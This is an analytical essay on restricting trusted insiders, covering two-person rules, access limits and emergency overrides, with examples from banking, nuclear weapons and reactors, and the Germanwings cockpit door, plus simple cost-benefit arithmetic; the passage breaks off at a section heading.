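# Restricting Trusted Insiders: When Two-Person Rules and Access Limits Reduce Risk and When They Create It

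## What controls on insiders do and what they cost

An insider is someone whose authorised access to a system gives them the means to harm it, on purpose or by mistake. Bank managers, airline pilots, reactor operators, nurses and computer administrators are all insiders, and so is an AI agent once a company has given it working credentials. Hardly any insiders ever do serious harm, but organisations still restrict them, mostly in one of three ways: they require a second person before a dangerous action can go ahead, give each person less access, or put up a barrier that works no matter who tries to get past it. Requiring a second person is an older practice than the paired missile-launch crews that made it famous. *Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a history for Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, describes its use in the two-lock safes that carried gold from London towards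 Paris in 1855.

Every such restriction also applies to people who mean well. A nurse may need approval from a colleague who is at lunch, and a door locked against attackers also keeps out rescuers. A restriction can therefore lower or raise the total risk, and the fairly simple calculation below helps determine which.

### Four kinds of insider

Researchers do not agree on what an insider threat is. *NC3 Insider Threats* (Schouten, 2019), an essay on the staff of nuclear command systems, mentions a review that found forty-two definitions. A 2008 guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) counted only people who act with malice, while the US government's Insider Threat Task Force also counts people who do harm "unwittingly". The wider definition is more useful for choosing controls, because a control that stops a thief may not stop an honest employee who has been tricked.

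Malicious insiders intend to steal or do damage. Leonid Smirnov had worked for years at the Luch Production Association in Podolsk, Russia, when he stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from it in 1992. Bunn and Sagan (2014), two scholars of nuclear security, describe the case in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, which collects insider failures from banks, armies, intelligence agencies and nuclear sites.

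Coerced insiders do harm because someone is threatening them or their families. At the Northern Bank in Belfast, the vault opened only if two managers worked together. In December 2004 a gang took control of the homes of two bank officials, Chris Ward and Kevin McMullan, and held members of their families. Pedersen recounts that the two men went to work the next day, waited until the other staff had left at six, and let the gang in. The gang took £26.5 million. Prosecutors later charged Ward as a willing accomplice, but a court acquitted him.

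A deceived insider believes that he is doing something harmless. Bunn described one in a panel talk, the Stanford Center for International Security and Cooperation's *Insider Threats* (2017). Before an escape from a New York prison, one insider knowingly helped the inmates. Another thought he was trading small favours for information about other prisoners, but he also handed over hamburger meat, supplied by the first insider, that contained hacksaws.

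Other insiders are careless or mistaken. While director of the CIA, John Deutch handled highly classified material on an insecure computer connected to the internet. Schouten suspects that negligent insiders are more common at nuclear facilities than malicious ones and can do as much harm, but he has no count to support this.

Some people don't fit neatly into any of the four groups. The best available evidence indicates that Bruce Ivins, a US Army scientist, mailed the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people. Bunn and Sagan think he wanted to revive interest in anthrax research and did not intend to kill. His motive hardly matters for choosing controls. He belongs with the malicious insiders because he knew what he was doing and would have worked around an obstacle.

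### Why guards and vetting are not enough

Nuclear sites have traditionally relied on what Schouten calls "guns, gates, and guards". These are mostly meant to stop outsiders, and gates let authorised people through. The IAEA's 2008 guide lists three advantages that insiders have over outsiders: access, authority and knowledge of the site. These let an insider choose the weakest target and the best time to act, and use methods unavailable to outsiders.

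Knowledge may be the worst of the three. Robert Hanssen, who spied for Moscow from inside FBI counterintelligence, searched the bureau's database for his name to see whether anyone was investigating him. At a Russian nuclear institute that Bunn visited, staff had to pass two radiation monitors in the corridor leading to the vault. On Thursdays a neighbouring building released enough radiation to set off the more sensitive monitor, so the staff switched it off that day. Everyone who worked there would have known that stolen material was less likely to be detected on a Thursday. Guards are insiders too. In one database that Bunn and Sagan cite, they committed 41 percent of the insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites.

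Vetting helps less than managers tend to think. Aldrich Ames passed lie-detector tests while he was betraying the CIA. A background check shows what a person was like on one date, but many insiders turn against their employer only after years in the job. Vetting also can't reveal that criminals will later coerce a bank official by threatening his family.

Watching for warning signs looks more promising, but a manager who acted on every sign might restrict many harmless employees. In a study of computer sabotage at critical infrastructure, 97 percent of the saboteurs had worried a supervisor or a colleague before the attack. The researchers started with known saboteurs, so the figure doesn't show how many harmless employees behaved just as oddly.

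### Three ways to restrict someone

The two-person rule requires two authorised people to take part before an action can happen. AI developers call it two-party control or two-party authorisation, and NIST, the US standards institute, calls it dual authorisation. myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization* reproduces NIST's recommendation that organisations consider rotating the duty to make collusion harder. Collusion is when two or more insiders cooperate to defeat a control that relies on them to check each other.

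Under a two-person rule, the second person can stop a malicious insider who works alone. They can also catch a mistake if they check, but they often rubber-stamp the decision, approving it without checking. Whether the rule protects against deception depends on the second person's information. Two people who read the same forged message will probably both believe it. The rule works against coercion when a gang can reach only one of the two people, which is why the Northern Bank robbers went to two houses.

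Access limits work even if nobody is alert at the critical moment. Least privilege means giving each person only the access their current task requires. Compartmentation divides information or systems so that no one person can reach all of them. People cannot steal, surrender, be tricked into giving up or accidentally destroy what they cannot reach, so these limits reduce the risk from all four kinds of insider. Bunn gives the example of Chelsea Manning, an army private who could read secret cables from American diplomatic posts all over the world, though her job did not require it. With narrower access, she could have leaked far less.

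The people who run access controls are usually privileged users, such as system administrators, who can change or bypass the restrictions that bind everyone else. NIST addresses this with separation of duties, for instance by keeping the staff who administer access away from the audit records. According to STIG Viewer's copy of *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, this is meant only to reduce the risk of abuse "without collusion". Limiting who can see information also divides the evidence of a threat. Before Nidal Hasan, an army psychiatrist, shot thirteen people dead at Fort Hood in 2009, two FBI-led task forces each thought the other was following his emails to an al-Qaeda cleric. Sixteen further messages went unread in the bureau's database.

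Confinement leaves people their access but limits what they can do with it. Radiation monitors at exits and tamper-evident seals both do this. An AI developer may let engineers run a model but use software to prevent them from copying its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone with a copy could run the model without the developer's safeguards. In principle, a barrier stops a coerced or mistaken person as well as a malicious one, but these barriers are weaker than they look. A study of 120 types of seal found that testers could defeat every one without being detected by the usual inspection, in about five minutes on average. A security expert whom Bunn interviewed carried a radioactive sample through a manufacturer's own monitor undetected three times out of five.

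An effective barrier may also keep legitimate operators from acting, which is called lockout. Designers often provide an emergency override, also known as break-glass access, that lets operators bypass the control when waiting would do harm and logs each use. The override reduces the harm from delay, but it also gives a malicious insider another way in. Limiting the damage then depends on whether someone reads the log soon enough.

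### The arithmetic of a second person

Suppose that one operator can at present carry out a dangerous action alone, and that the organisation is thinking of requiring a particular colleague to join in. Six quantities matter:

- p, the chance in a given year that an insider attempts a harmful act
- q, the chance that the second person colludes, is deceived or rubber-stamps
- L, the loss if the harmful act succeeds
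- r, the number of emergencies a year that call for the same action
- a, the chance that a given person is available when an emergency comes
- D, the loss from a delayed response

Risk here is probability times consequence, the usual definition and the one from which Schouten starts. Without the rule the expected yearly loss from insiders is pL. With the rule the act succeeds only if the second person fails as well, so the expected loss drops to pqL. The saving is

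**p(1 − q)L**

Now the cost. A lone operator can answer an emergency with probability a. If the two people's absences are independent, both are available with probability a². The rule therefore adds a − a² to the chance of delay in each emergency, and over a year it costs

**r(a − a²)D**

plus routine friction, meaning the time that the second person spends on all the ordinary, harmless actions.

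Suppose, as an invented example, that p = 0.01, q = 0.2, L = 1,000 in any unit, r = 2 and a = 0.98. The rule prevents an expected loss of 0.01 × 0.8 × 1,000 = 8 a year. Since a − a² is 0.0196, it also adds an expected loss of 0.0392 × D a year. If D, the loss from a delayed response, is 50, the rule adds about 2 a year and is well worth having. If D is 500, it adds about 20, more than twice the loss it prevents. The insiders are equally dangerous in both cases, but the rule does more harm than good once D exceeds roughly 204, or a somewhat lower value once friction is included.

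The formula is crude. It undervalues the two-person rule because it leaves out deterrence, and some people will never try if they know they need a partner. Mistakes need a separate calculation with their own p, q and L. Access limits reduce L instead. Halving L in the example would save 5 a year without making anyone wait for a colleague, as long as no emergency requires the access the organisation removed.

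The obvious way to reduce delay is to add approvers. Suppose any two approvers may act together, with a and q unchanged.

| People in the pool | Chance that fewer than two are available | Possible pairs | Chance that at least one possible partner lets a harmful act through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 1 | 20% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 3 | 36% |
| 5 | under 0.0001% | 10 | 59% |

Adding one person nearly eliminates the delay, at least while absences are independent (a public holiday or a network failure can remove everyone at once). The right-hand column gets worse because an insider can ask one colleague after another until someone agrees. The figures there are calculated on the assumption that nobody reports a refusal. If the first refusal raised an alarm, the insider would have only one try and the figure would stay at 20 percent, so recording refused requests may reduce the risk more than adding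 careful approvers. A larger pool also gives outsiders more people to recruit, and each new member has their own p. Splitting a cryptographic key among several people involves the same trade-off between lost access and collusion.

After death threats in 1984, Indira Gandhi's security service added guards at her residence. Two guards killed her that October, one a long-standing favourite and the other a recent addition. According to Sagan, speaking at the Stanford Center for International Security and Cooperation, they had conspired to get onto the same detail. Sagan had earlier warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra security forces at nuclear sites could increase the risk they were meant to reduce, through three mechanisms: one bad guard can defeat the whole force, guards leave the work to each other, and managers who feel safer take more risks. In *How a System Backfires*,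 Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported the first two mechanisms. *Redundancy and Reliability*, a short theoretical paper, also finds that free-riding can make a more redundant system less reliable.

Bunn partly disagreed, replying in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that a small guard force may not have enough people for a two-person rule, whereas a larger one can ensure that no guard is ever alone where one insider could cause a catastrophe. The two views can both be right, because extra guards reduce risk if the organisation assigns them in pairs to critical tasks and chooses the pairs itself, but add risk if each gets the same unsupervised access as the existing guards.

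### Why the second person fails more often than the first

Even if an insider has only a 1% chance of attempting harm in a given year, the chance that the second person fails to stop an attempt, q, may be much higher than 1%. A harmful act would succeed about once in 10,000 years if q were 0.01, but about once in 500 years if q were 0.2.

The high figure for q is more believable because p describes an ordinary employee in an ordinary year, whereas q applies only once somebody has decided to do harm and can choose the moment, the pretext and often the partner. Engineers face a similar problem with redundant components. *On the Limitations of Redundancies in the Improvement of System Reliability* (Paté-Cornell, Dillon and Guikema, 2004) points out that adding one halves the chance of failure, as some programme managers believe it does, only if the components fail independently, which they rarely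 do. A common-cause failure is one fault or deception that defeats several safeguards at once. At the Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow in 1983, two guards each knew part of the vault combination. An employee told the robbers which two, and the robbers defeated both halves of the control with the same threat by pouring a flammable liquid over both guards.

Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, distinguishes failures with a common external cause, such as that one, from failures in which one component brings down the next. Among people, the equivalent of the second kind would be one person persuading another. Yellman also complains that an earlier article overstated the pitfalls of redundancy. He has a point, because in the invented example a second person who fails one time in five still removes four-fifths of the expected loss.

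Inattention also raises q. If p is tiny, nearly every request an approver sees is honest, and people stop reading them after a few hundred. The check is therefore likely to work worse when attacks are rarer. Thieves may also get the second key without the keyholder's help. In 1855 the thieves got a wax impression of one safe key from a railway insider and made their own impression of the other, which an employee at Folkestone kept in an unlocked cupboard.

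It is hard to say how often insiders conspire. Bunn and Sagan cite a database in which conspiracies made up about 10 percent of the crimes. Bunn later described a Sandia study of heists from heavily guarded sites, in which heists by several insiders were more common than heists by one. The difference may arise partly because lone thieves fail at sites where a vault needs two people, so they never enter the record. Neither source gives an estimate of q, because neither counts the attempts that a second person stopped.

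### When waiting is safe

D varies more between systems than anything else in the formula, mainly because some systems have a safe state, a condition in which people can leave them alone without harm, and others don't. If a bank vault's second keyholder is ill, the vault can stay shut until the next day, which only inconveniences customers. An aircraft in flight has no safe state until it lands. Shutting down a nuclear reactor does not by itself make it safe to leave, because the core still needs cooling. Bunn argued that the release at Fukushima in 2011 would have been smaller if operators had been able to restore power and pump in water.

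The NIST guidance addresses this problem but does not fully resolve it. Under the text reproduced by myctrl.tools, organisations should consider the risk of dual authorisation where public or environmental safety needs an immediate response. Tenable's *AC 3(2)* words the same control differently and does not require dual authorisation in such cases. That wording suits a system in which any delay is dangerous, but it also gives a malicious insider an incentive to declare an emergency.

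### How organisations misjudge both sides

Few organisations know their own p, q or D, and the *Worst Practices Guide* mostly records people guessing them badly. They tend to underestimate the threat from insiders. In a survey of nuclear security experts from most of the countries that hold weapons-usable material, most considered a threat from a single malicious insider highly credible, but none said the same of several insiders working together. Organisations with carefully selected staff seem especially prone to underestimating the threat, because they keep telling themselves how loyal their people are.

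Organisations add security rules and overlook how those rules affect the people who must follow them. A new alarm system at the Y-12 nuclear weapons complex in Tennessee set off ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the cameras for checking them had been broken for months. By the time three protesters, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences in 2012, the guards had more or less stopped responding to alarms. Bunn and Sagan quote one expert's estimate that at least 30 percent of the security rules in any large organisation are pointless or harmful. That figure is a practitioner's guess and too rough to rely on, but people who meet enough senseless rules do start to ignore the sensible ones. Restrictions may even make insiders more likely to attack. In the study of computer sabotage, 92 percent of the attacks followed a bad event at work, such as a demotion or a dispute,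 and an employee could easily see a sudden loss of access as the same kind of event.

The guide is limited as evidence because it is a collection of failures, chosen for the lessons they offer. It cannot show how often the same controls worked, and it notes that secrecy has probably hidden other serious cases.

At the Stanford panel, Bunn also described a uranium processing worker at Y-12 who noticed a colleague with rare skills behaving strangely and reported him. Managers barred the colleague from the uranium for a couple of weeks while they looked into it. The boss then turned on the worker who had reported him, because the work would now be weeks behind. Bunn guessed that the worker would never report anyone again.

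## Nuclear weapons and reactors: two people for every dangerous act

A nuclear weapon must always work when the proper authority orders its use and never work otherwise. Specialists call this the always/never problem. In a book excerpt reproduced in the blog post *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, Scott Sagan concludes that the US military handled this problem during the Cold War less well than people knew at the time, but better than they should have expected.

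The Air Force calls these two goals "positive control" and "nuclear surety". *The myth of the big red button*, Wiese's article for a missile base in Wyoming, quotes an instructor who defines the first as the ability to launch on the president's order whatever the obstacles, and the second as the ability to prevent a launch without that order. Most locks that help prevent an unauthorized launch also hinder an authorized one. Enemy missiles could reach the silos in about half an hour, so planners have tended to treat delay as nearly as bad as a rogue launch.

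### How a Minuteman launch works

The Minuteman is a long-range missile that sits in an underground silo. In each squadron, as Blair, Philippe and Weiner (2020) point out in *Right of Launch*, ten people control 50 missiles. They work in five launch control centres, two officers to a centre. The equipment has changed since the 1960s, but a launch now goes through these steps:

1. A coded order reaches the crew.
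2. The two officers check that the order is genuine by comparing its codes with sealed authenticators in a safe. Crews called these "cookies", according to the National Park Service's *Minuteman Missle*. The safe has two locks and each officer can open only one, so neither can reach the authenticators alone.
3. They enter an unlock code that came with the order. Until they do, the missiles ignore any launch command.
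4. They turn the launch controls together. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Launching Missiles* describes two keys, 12 feet apart, in the older Minuteman II. Wiese describes one key and three switches in the present system, which the two officers must turn at the same moment.
5. This sends a "launch vote" to the missiles. One vote is not enough, and a second crew in another centre has to send its own.

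No single officer can cause a launch at any of these steps. Even a rogue pair would need a second rogue pair elsewhere, and all four would still lack the unlock code.

One officer can't stop a launch either. An officer who refuses to turn a key blocks their own crew's vote, but any two of the other four crews can supply the votes needed. If a crew tries to inhibit an authorised launch, several other crews together can override it. For refusals alone to keep the crews from launching, at least one officer in each of four crews would have to refuse, and even then an aircraft could launch the missiles by radio.

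An invented example shows why the designers settled on two votes. Suppose that each crew has a 10% chance of failing to vote on a genuine order, because someone refuses or a cable breaks, and a 0.1% chance of voting without an order. If the five crews behave independently, the results are:

| Votes needed | Chance that a genuine order fails | Chance of a launch without an order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 0.5% |
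| 2 | 0.05% | 0.001% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 0.000001% |
| 5 | 41% | practically zero |

Requiring votes from two crews instead of one makes a rogue launch about 500 times less likely, and a genuine order still fails only about once in 2,000 times. Requiring votes from all five crews would make the missiles unreliable and add very little safety.

If an order is forged with matching codes, the crews are not independent, because they would all receive the same message. Time's *Could Terrorists Launch America's Nuclear Missiles?* recounts that in 1993 unauthorised people aboard a flying command post had access to the book of unlock codes because its custodian had mishandled it. The Navy once overhauled its whole system because it worried about crews carrying out unauthorised orders. More crews would not have helped in either case, because the weakness was in what the crews relied on to recognise an order.

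### Coded locks and the fear that they would work too well

A permissive action link is a coded lock that keeps a nuclear warhead from arming until someone enters the right code. It protects against anyone who gets hold of the weapon, including the soldiers who guard it. According to Blair and colleagues, technicians unlock these links before fitting the warheads to land-based and submarine missiles. Protection at launch therefore comes from the separate code that enables the missile.

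Officers who might have to fight with the weapons saw a danger in both kinds of code. If an attack destroyed headquarters or garbled the message, a crew could have a genuine order but be unable to launch. Bruce Blair, who served as a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s and later studied nuclear command at Princeton, claimed that until 1977 the unlock code was 00000000 and that every crew knew it. The usual explanation for his story is that officers feared being locked out.

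The Air Force told Congress that no one had ever used eight zeroes to enable or launch a Minuteman. Blair (2015) disputed this with the Air Force's own documents. The 1973 technical manual has the code switches set to eight zeroes "under normal conditions", and the launch checklist has no step for entering another code. That step first appears in the March 1978 manual. Blair also quotes an official history from 1977, since declassified, which says the Air Force needed to remove the enabling code from the launch centres to end their "independent launch capability". The words "under normal conditions" might allow for a different setting in wartime, but the history is hard to reconcile with the Air Force's denial, because the code could be removed from the launch centres only if the crews had it.

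The Air Force made the change mostly to save money. Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, wanted fewer crews, each on duty more often, so it decided to let one officer sleep during the shift. The programme cut the number of crew members by a third, according to Nuclear Companion's *Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting*. A sleeping officer can't watch a colleague, so the Air Force replaced part of the two-person rule with a real code. Blair adds that crews had been sleeping on duty all along, against the rules, and that their superiors had ignored it. Replacing part of the rule with a code probably improved security, because a code that someone else holds works even when nobody in the room is alert.

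The unlock code protects much less once a war has begun. Blair and colleagues imagine a president ordering a small nuclear strike while leaving the White House in a hurry. A selective code would release only the missiles for that strike, but a president who feared losing contact might also send codes for further strikes, or a universal code that releases everything. From then on, two crews in a squadron could launch without any new order from the president, at a time when control over escalation mattered most. Replacing the codes often takes a full day at a missile base, and submarines may need days or weeks to return to port for theirs. Blair and colleagues conclude that the United States should rely less on limited strikes. They don't estimate how likely a president is to send the universal code, so the size of the risk is unknown.

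### One person at the top

The checks described so far begin after the president has decided. In *Trump and the Nuclear Football* (Harshaw, 2017), Blair explained that the procedure first connects the president with about a dozen senior military and civilian advisers. The president then proves his identity to a Pentagon duty officer by reading the right response from a laminated card known as the biscuit. The advisers can object, but none has a veto. *Q&A* (Jacobson, 2018) reported that no Cabinet member could curb the president's authority to order a strike.

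The two-person rule applies to junior launch officers but not to the president, who can start a nuclear war with one order. An unauthorized launch by the officers would require four conspirators and a code. Launch crews can check that an order comes from the president, but not that the president is sane. Harold Hering, an Air Force major training for missile duty, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president, and the Air Force discharged him in 1975.

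Blair made the case for involving a second official in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, published by the Arms Control Association. He accepted that the current launch procedure is fast enough to get an order out before an attack destroys the forces. But he warned that the same speed could let a president push commanders into a first strike without apparent cause, and that nobody could stop a deranged president. Conversely, if an enemy attack seemed to be on its way, the procedure might push a reasonable president towards a launch that he would have rejected with more time.

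The arguments against requiring a second official are mostly about time and legitimacy. A vice-president or defence secretary might be asleep, out of contact or dead, and an enemy who knew that two people had to agree could stop retaliation by killing either one. Some also object that an appointed official shouldn't be able to overrule an elected commander-in-chief. Allowing any of several officials to approve would solve the problem of absence, but a president could then look for one willing to agree. In October 1973, Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. The attorney general refused and resigned, his deputy also refused, and the third official in line carried out the order.

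Much of the disagreement goes away if the rule covers only first use. A president who wants to start a nuclear war when no attack is under way can nearly always wait an hour for a second opinion, and that delay would do little harm and could prevent the war. The case for the rule is much weaker for retaliation. But a rule limited to first use would not help with a false alarm, because the mistaken warning would make a first strike look like retaliation. Consulting a second official who was looking at the same false warning would not help much either.

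### Sagan's warning about extra guards

The two-vote system works because its designers added people in a way that made a rogue launch harder. Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* examines less careful additions, particularly the extra guards that many Americans wanted at nuclear sites after the attacks of September 2001. The first of his three mechanisms by which adding people can backfire is common-cause failure. Ghaffarzadegan retells his comparison with aircraft engines, in which a second engine helps if the first one stops but could also catch fire and bring down the plane. Similarly, if one guard in 1,000 is corrupt, a force of ten has about a 1% chance of including at least one corrupt guard, and a force of fifty has about a 5% chance.

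To illustrate the second mechanism, shirking, Sagan took a lone guard who is 75% effective and assumed that each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn objected that the result depends almost entirely on the subtraction. He tried multiplying everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95 for each new guard instead. If a force succeeds whenever at least one guard does, its overall effectiveness comes out as follows:

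| Guards | Subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Under Sagan's assumption, adding a third guard slightly reduces security, and six guards provide none. Bunn found this implausible because many facilities employ large guard forces, and the people who run them evidently don't see effectiveness fall to nothing. Bunn's argument is more convincing on this point, but his multipliers are also guesses, since neither man had data on how much real guards shirk.

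Bunn also thought that more guards could make each one braver. Guards at some US power plants had told interviewers that they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they were hopelessly outgunned. A larger force can also better withstand a traitor. One traitor among five defenders may decide a fight against three attackers, but one among twenty probably won't. Yet Bunn added to Sagan's list of dangers. After 2001, some plants seem to have met new security requirements by working their guards longer hours, hiring in a hurry and holding down pay, all of which could make individual guards worse at the job.

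In Ghaffarzadegan's simulation, the third mechanism, overconfidence among managers, did not reduce security by itself, but it allowed one corrupt guard to do serious damage easily. His model also shows how the first mechanism can reinforce itself. He kept the capacity to supervise guards fixed while the force grew, so each round of hiring made infiltration easier and security fell, and administrators responded by hiring again. The obvious remedy is to expand supervision along with the force, which the simulated administrators never did.

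Other critics questioned whether the theory of redundant machines applies to guards. Ghaffarzadegan reports that Apostolakis doubted whether an extra guard counts as redundancy, since one guard can't necessarily do the whole job alone. Shirking is a serious danger when several people watch a fence, because each can assume that another is looking. It is less of a danger under the two-person rule in a launch centre, where nothing happens unless both officers act, although one may still accept the other's reading of a message without checking it.

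Bunn proposed settling the matter with evidence from mock attacks, which US nuclear sites already stage using weapons similar to those in laser tag. Analysts could compare the results for guard forces of different sizes. But the guards would know that a test was coming and would probably shirk less than usual, so the results would be more useful for judging how well a force fights than how boredom affects it.

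### When colleagues protect each other

A two-person rule also depends on partners being willing to report each other. The US military vets everyone who works with nuclear weapons through a Personnel Reliability Program, which relies partly on colleagues noticing when someone becomes unfit. The program screens for officers who might launch without an order or refuse a genuine one.

Screening misses some dangerous people. Schouten describes Abrams's 1991 study of the Bangor submarine base in Washington State, which then held 1,700 nuclear weapons. In one year, people whom the screening programme had certified as reliable committed two murders, a murder-suicide and a suicide. Four cases among roughly 1,000 certified people don't prove that the screening was useless, since nobody knows how many dangerous people it kept out. But Schouten considers colleagues' unwillingness to report each other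 a major obstacle to finding dangerous people in time.

In January 2014, for example, the Air Force announced that missile officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had cheated on their monthly proficiency tests. Investigators had discovered the cheating during a drug inquiry, when they found that officers were texting each other answers. The first count was 34 officers, including some who had known about the cheating and kept quiet. It later rose above 90, about half of the launch officers at the base. The pass mark was 90%, but officers believed that their careers depended on perfect scores. Nine commanders lost their posts.

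All these officers had passed the reliability screening, and their daily work included checking a partner. Yet the Air Force learned of the cheating by accident. Many officers thought the test was unfair, and this seems to have combined with group loyalty to make helping a friend look decent and reporting one look like betrayal. Reporting can also bring trouble, as it did for the worker at Y-12 who faced an angry boss after reporting a colleague.

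Sharing test answers is far less serious than taking part in mass killing, and these officers still had no unlock codes, so the cheating doesn't show that they might have conspired to launch a missile. It is more relevant to small breaches, which partners see first and can easily excuse. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Leaving the Door Open to More Scrutiny* describes two cases in which missile crews left open a door that keeps intruders out of the launch centre. The general in charge blamed poor discipline rather than poor training. Blair mentions nearly 1,500 reportable incidents with Air Force nuclear weapons from 2009 to 2013, though many were mechanical faults and only some were deliberate violations.

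### Sabotage at nuclear power plants

Reactor operators face a different version of the always/never problem, because they need to keep saboteurs away from equipment that the staff may have to reach quickly. Rodney Wilkinson, a contractor at the Koeberg plant in South Africa, spent months smuggling in mines for the armed wing of the African National Congress. *Exploring the human dimension of nuclear security* recounts that he first tested the guards with bottles of whisky and vodka about the size of the mines. They caught him at least once and let him off with a warning. The mines exploded in December 1982 and delayed the plant's opening by 18 months. Managers had expected an attack that week, but the French builder had threatened to claim compensation if security held up the work.

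On 5 August 2014, somebody opened a valve at the Doel 4 reactor in Belgium, and some 65,000 litres of lubricating oil drained from the steam turbine in 37 minutes, according to VRT NWS's *Enquiry into Doel 4 sabotage centres on terrorism*. The turbine suffered serious damage, with repairs estimated at 30 million euros. The valve was intact, and the Belgian nuclear regulator thought a worker had probably opened it on purpose, as World Nuclear News reported in *Doel 4 shuts down after worker action*. The regulator found no effect on the safety of workers or the public. The reactor stayed shut until 19 December.

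Investigators never identified the culprit. There were no cameras near the valve, and the badge system was poor, according to The Brussels Times' *Enquiry into nuclear plant sabotage comes to no conclusion*. The plant introduced a "four eyes" rule only afterwards, requiring at least two people to be present in strategic areas. The operator also installed many more cameras, put additional locks on major installations, closed some areas to some staff and tightened access controls, according to Electrabel's *Doel 4*. The Brussels Times reported that the regulator also decided to impose stricter measures on every Belgian nuclear plant.

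The new rules would make it harder for one person acting alone to repeat the sabotage, but nobody knows whether the 2014 saboteur acted alone. Closing areas to staff who don't need to enter them is probably the safest of the changes, because it reduces the number of possible saboteurs without making anyone wait for a partner. Locks are more awkward, because turbine oil systems have drains partly so that crews can empty them in a fire, and a padlock on one could turn a small fire into a large one.

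### The regulator and the price of a second person

In the United States the argument has been about plants that make nuclear fuel. In 2011 staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed that two qualified people be present whenever anyone handled sensitive nuclear material, sealed a container of it or took an inventory. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, describes what happened next in *The NRC and Nuclear Terrorism* (2013). The staff put the cost at $165,000 for the three most sensitive plants and about $550,000 for eight others. Licence holders said they were concerned about the impact. In 2013 the commissioners demanded a cost-benefit analysis before the rule could go ahead, and the staff postponed it indefinitely.

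Lyman pointed out that the Department of Energy had used such a rule at its own sites for decades. He also argued that nobody could sensibly calculate the costs and benefits of preventing the theft of enough material for a bomb. That seems too strong, because the NRC could have worked backwards from the cost, and the result supports his conclusion. If such a theft led to losses of $100 billion, a made-up but reasonable figure, spending $165,000 would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of that loss by about one in 600,000. The cost might be higher if the staff left out the second worker's time, but even at ten times the price, the rule would need to lower the chance by only about one in 60,000.

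Late one evening in January 1979, David Learned Dale, a contract technician, drove into a General Electric fuel plant in Wilmington, North Carolina. The guards accepted his driving licence as a pass because its background was the same blue as a permanent employee's badge. He walked through a door with a broken lock, took low-enriched uranium from the vault and left within the hour. A two-person rule might have stopped him if someone had enforced it at night. Low-enriched uranium can't be used directly in a bomb, so the theft is stronger evidence for a rule at the less sensitive plants than at the three that worried Lyman most.

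### Locked doors in an emergency

Nuclear power plants lock their vital areas against saboteurs because these areas contain equipment whose failure or destruction could lead to a release of radiation. The same rooms hold pumps and valves that operators may have to work by hand if the controls fail. In June 1985, the steam generators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio lost all their feedwater, the water that carries heat away from the reactor. Operators had to hurry to equipment behind locked doors to restore the supply. They succeeded, but a lost key or a dead card reader would have delayed them while the reactor was losing its cooling.

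NRC regulations deal with this through an emergency override. Plants must control entry to vital areas, but they must also give authorised people rapid access in an emergency. A plant can suspend security measures when safety immediately requires it, provided that at least a licensed senior operator approves. Letting one person lift the controls is reasonable when damage grows by the minute, but it also lets a malicious senior operator, or anyone able to fake an emergency, get around them. A false emergency would at least be easy to notice, since the rest of the control-room crew could see from their own instruments whether anything was wrong.

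The choice of lock raises the same problem. Electronic locks that stay shut in a power cut may keep out the operators trying to restore power, but if the locks open, whoever cut the power can walk in. Mechanical keys kept in the control room are a sensible compromise, because operators can use them without electricity and would notice if a colleague took one for no good reason.

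## Germanwings Flight 9525: the locked cockpit door and the two-person cockpit

On 24 March 2015 Andreas Lubitz, the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525, waited until the captain went to the lavatory, locked him out of the cockpit and flew the aircraft into the French Alps. All 150 people on board died. The lock was meant to keep hijackers out. Within days many airlines began to require a second person in the cockpit whenever one pilot left it, but German and Swiss airlines dropped the requirement two years later. In May 2026 the European regulator recommended it again, this time mainly in case a pilot falls ill.

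### How the door works

The hijackers of 11 September 2001 got into the cockpits of four airliners. The International Civil Aviation Organisation then required reinforced doors that could keep out intruders and withstand small-arms fire, as The National's *How can aircraft cockpits be protected from threats from pilots or passengers?* (2026) recounts. The door on the Germanwings aircraft, an Airbus A320, had a bullet-proof skin and three electric locks that engaged as soon as it closed. BEA's *Final Report* (2016), by the French air accident investigators, describes how the crew got through it:

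1. Someone outside types the ordinary code on a keypad. A buzzer sounds in the cockpit for one second, and the pilots can see on a camera who is there.
2. A pilot holds a switch at UNLOCK and the visitor pushes the door open. If nobody touches the switch, the door stays locked.
3. If nobody answers, and the crew outside fear that the pilots are unconscious, they type an emergency code. The buzzer sounds for 15 seconds, and then the door unlocks for five.
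4. A pilot inside can refuse at any time by moving the switch to LOCK. This cancels the request and disables the keypad for five minutes, and the pilot can renew the five minutes as often as he likes.

The emergency code lets crew outside the cockpit open the door if the pilots have collapsed. The LOCK position lets someone inside block the code, because a hijacker could force a flight attendant to reveal it. A conscious person inside can therefore keep the door locked, which is sensible as long as that person is trustworthy. In a power failure the locks release, though the door stays closed.

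Pilots also had a manual lock in case the electric ones failed. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set up a task force after the crash, and data from ten airlines suggested pilots used the manual lock about once in 250,000 flights, according to FlightGlobal. EASA conceded in its analysis that nobody had fully assessed the risk of someone misusing the manual lock from inside the cockpit.

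### The flight of 24 March 2015

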